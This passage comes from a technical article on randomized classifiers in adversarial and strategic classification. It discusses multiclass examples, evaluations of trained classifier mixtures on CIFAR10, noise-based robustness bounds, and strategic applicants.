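The mixture beats the better classifier for some $\alpha$ exactly when $D$ is larger than the difference between $W(h_1)$ and $W(h_2)$, and then $\alpha = 1/2$ is the best choice. In the example with $f_1$ and $f_2$, mixing helps because $D$ is 1/2 and the difference is 0. It doesn't help for the thresholds 0 and 0.5 in the Gaussian example, where $D$ is 0.

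### Three or more classes

With more than two classes there is no single probability $p$ to cut at a level $t$, and the argument for deterministic classifiers fails. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely classes in the plane, whose inputs all lie at $(0,\,1)$, $(1,\,0)$ and $(-1,\,0)$ respectively. The attacker can change an input's two coordinates by a combined total of at most 1. It can therefore move inputs from all three classes to the origin, where no classifier can tell them apart, so the error rate under attack is at least 2/3. The paper's proposed classifier achieves this rate by giving each class probability 1/3 at the origin and, at other points that two classes can reach, giving each of those two classes probability 1/2.

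An optimal classifier doesn't have to give each class probability 1/3 at the origin, although the paper claims it does. A classifier that always outputs the first class gets all inputs of that class right and all others wrong, whatever the attacker does, so its error rate is also 2/3. Equal probabilities treat the classes evenly, but they don't make the classifier more robust overall.

Randomizing does help the classifier if the attacker can move inputs from any two classes to the same point, but not inputs from all three. For example, suppose the three classes are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1.8, and the attacker can move inputs by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. Any two classes then share some reachable points, but no point is reachable from all three, since even the centre of the triangle is 1.04 from each corner. A deterministic classifier protects a class only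 if it outputs that class at every point reachable from it. Because any two classes share reachable points, it can protect at most one, and its error rate under attack is at least 2/3. A randomized classifier can give each of the two classes probability 1/2 at the points they share. The attacker then succeeds at most half the time, and the error rate is 1/2.

The attacker can keep any classifier's error rate at 1/2 or higher by sending half of each class to the point it shares with one neighbour and half to the point it shares with the other. Two classes are then equally common at each of the three meeting points. The example has an exact mixed equilibrium with a lower error rate than any deterministic classifier can guarantee, even though attacks carry no penalty.

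Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, use graph theory to study problems of this kind for discrete data. They point out that most earlier theory covers only two classes. The image dataset CIFAR10 has ten, so the two-class result does not rule out a benefit from randomization there.

### What happened to the trained mixtures

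Pinot and colleagues turned Theorem 2 into a training method, Boosted Adversarial Training. It trains one network adversarially, then perturbs the training images to fool that network and trains a second network on the perturbed images in the ordinary way. The defender uses the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with 0.2.

In results reported in 2020, the mixture had an accuracy of 0.55 on CIFAR10 under PGD with a budget of 8 brightness steps, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the accuracies were 0.40 and 0.26. The mixture lost two or three percentage points of accuracy on unattacked images. Part of the CIFAR10 gain came from a better first network, which had an accuracy of 0.46 under attack on its own, so mixing added 9 of the 13 points.

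Those 9 points were close to the most that mixing could add. An attacker can ignore the second network and use the best attack on the first. The mixture's accuracy is then $0.8 \times 0.46$ plus 0.2 times the second network's accuracy on the same images, for a total of at most 0.57. To reach 0.55, the second network would have to get about nine in ten of these images right, and the attacker would have to find no better attack.

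Later tests did not confirm the gain. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, re-evaluated such mixtures on CIFAR10 with five network architectures and an attack designed for random ensembles. In every case, the mixture was less accurate than a single adversarially trained network. To explain why the first evaluation was too optimistic, they prove that the version of PGD that Pinot and colleagues adapted to mixtures can miss a successful perturbation even when all the classifiers are linear.

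The re-evaluation doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because the theorem concerns an attacker who is penalized for each perturbation, while PGD and the new attack are limited only by the budget. The theorem also requires a second classifier that flips the first one's output on a strip and agrees with it everywhere else, and a network trained on attacked images doesn't necessarily do this.

Meunier and colleagues jointly trained mixtures of up to four networks, attacking the current mixture and updating both the networks and their probabilities. On CIFAR10, the mixtures were just over one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network, and no less accurate without an attack. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. The researchers say it is difficult to draw precise conclusions from so few runs. They also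 tested with adapted gradient attacks, so Dbouk and Shanbhag's doubts may apply here too.

A classifier can also randomize by adding noise to its input. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* proves that if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, no attack with a Euclidean budget of $\varepsilon$ can raise the error rate by more than $2\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma) - 1$. This bound limits only the increase, so the total error rate can still be high. In the Gaussian example with free attacks, a budget of 0.5 and $\sigma = 1$, the bound is 0.197. The noisy sign of $x$ has an error rate of 0.240 without an attack and 0.362 with one. The increase of 0.122 is within the bound, but the classifier without noise has a lower error rate both with and without an attack.

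### When mixing deters an attack

The clearest evidence for randomizing comes from strategic classification, where applicants give up some utility to change their features. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) let the defender publish a distribution over classifiers and draw a new classifier from it for each applicant. Every applicant wants a positive decision, while the defender wants correct decisions. Geary and Gouk describe their results as generalizing those of Pinot and colleagues beyond zero-sum games.

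They compare a fair coin toss between two classifiers with using either one alone, and trace the difference to three effects. Some applicants could fool either classifier but not both, so they pick one and succeed only half the time. Others give up because a 50% chance of success is not worth the effort. The rest already have a 50% chance without changing anything and don't try to improve it. All three effects also occur in the Gaussian mixture of the thresholds 0 and 0.5. An attack on the −1 inputs just below 0 works only 60% of the time, the +1 inputs between 0.5 and 1 are not worth attacking, and the attacker doesn't move the −1 inputs between 0 and 0.5 because the mixture already misclassifies them 60% of the time.

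In strategic classification, these effects can also hurt, because some of the discouraged applicants deserve a positive decision. Mixing two equally good classifiers always helps if undeserving applicants are at least as common as deserving ones in every affected region and more common in at least one.

In one of their illustrations, a cluster of undeserving applicants lies between two clusters of deserving ones, and the defender can choose a single threshold. The best threshold between the clusters has an error rate of 0.61, while a coin toss between two thresholds has an error rate of 0.50. As in the example of Meunier and colleagues, this gain depends on which classifiers are available. There are equally many deserving and undeserving applicants, so giving everyone the same decision would also have an error rate of 0.50.

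The experiments with real data are more convincing. Geary and Gouk used decision trees, for which they could compute each applicant's best response exactly, so weak attacks were not a problem. Over all the costs of changing features that they tried, the best mixture of two trees was more accurate than the best single tree by at most 13, 8 and 15 percentage points on data sets about credit card fraud, loans and house prices, respectively. The advantage disappeared when the cost was very high or very low, just as the saving in the Gaussian example vanishes when $\lambda$ approaches 1 or 0. Using more than two trees improved accuracy only slightly more.

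A defender could also create uncertainty by using one fixed tree and keeping it secret. At first, this worked at least as well as the mixture on the fraud data. But once the applicants had pooled about 100 past decisions, they could largely identify the tree, and its accuracy dropped below that of the mixture, whose next draw can't be inferred from past decisions.

The drawback of randomizing the classifier is that two applicants with identical features may get different decisions. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) gives a general procedure that turns a randomized classifier into a deterministic one and preserves its robustness, partly so that the same input always gets the same label. The attacker in that paper faces no penalty for perturbing an input. With a penalty, no procedure can always preserve the full benefit of randomizing. In the Gaussian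 example with $\lambda = 0.5$, a coin toss holds the attacker to 0.166, but no deterministic classifier can hold the attacker below 0.234.
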